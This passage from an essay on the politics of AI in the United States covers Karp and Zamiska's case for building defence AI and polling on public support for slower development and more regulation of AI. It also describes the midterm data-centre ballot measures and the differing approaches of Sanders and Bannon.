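In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that America should build AI quickly, especially for weapons, and they criticize engineers who refuse to work for the armed forces. But they also think Silicon Valley has wasted a generation of talent on advertising, photo-sharing and food delivery. Unlike Andreessen, who trusts the market to find the best use for technology, they think the market often fails to produce what the country most needs. They want the country to choose common goals and build a shared culture around them.

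They argue that engineers owe America a debt, because its government, universities and laws made their fortunes possible. That is a better basis for loyalty than anything in the manifesto. A debt for past help doesn't lapse when another country starts growing faster, and it ties each person to a particular country. (It would tie Verdon mainly to Canada, which educated him.)

Their argument is also convenient for Palantir, which earns much of its money from the Pentagon and other government agencies. It doesn't win over the nationalists, because a company devoted to America's defence can still worry people who care most about their jobs and privacy. Allen discussed Palantir with the writer Robert Wright in August 2025, and the episode notes from Nonzero (2025) call the company a "bipartisan bête noire". When Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, spoke at the conference where Hawley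 gave his speech, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller told him that the AI industry shares almost no ideas with national conservatism.

### What do Americans want?

The public is closer to Hawley than to Andreessen on the speed of AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which 64 per cent of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent said the pace was about right and 8 per cent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half said so about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China, which is the accelerationists' main national argument.

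Most Republicans also want more regulation of AI. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of Republicans do, compared with 74 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Americans overall. Only 12 per cent of Americans want less. Democratic polling firms run Navigator, but the AP-NORC poll also found concern in both parties. However, "more regulation" could mean anything from age checks on chatbots to a ban on driverless trucks, so these Republicans may not support Hawley's programme.

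Some voters acted on their worries in the November midterms. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of respondents called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. The ballot results are weaker evidence of what voters think about AI itself, because people can vote against a data centre over its noise or its effect on electricity bills.

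The politicians who want to use this mood disagree about how. In September Bannon appeared at the same Washington event as Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, and both called for more safeguards. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Sanders wants Congress to pass laws, while Bannon would prefer Trump to take executive action because legislation will be complicated and slow. Bannon's preference is odd, given that he accuses technologists of not believing in self-government. It would leave the decision to Trump alone, and 67 per cent of the adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how Trump is handling AI.
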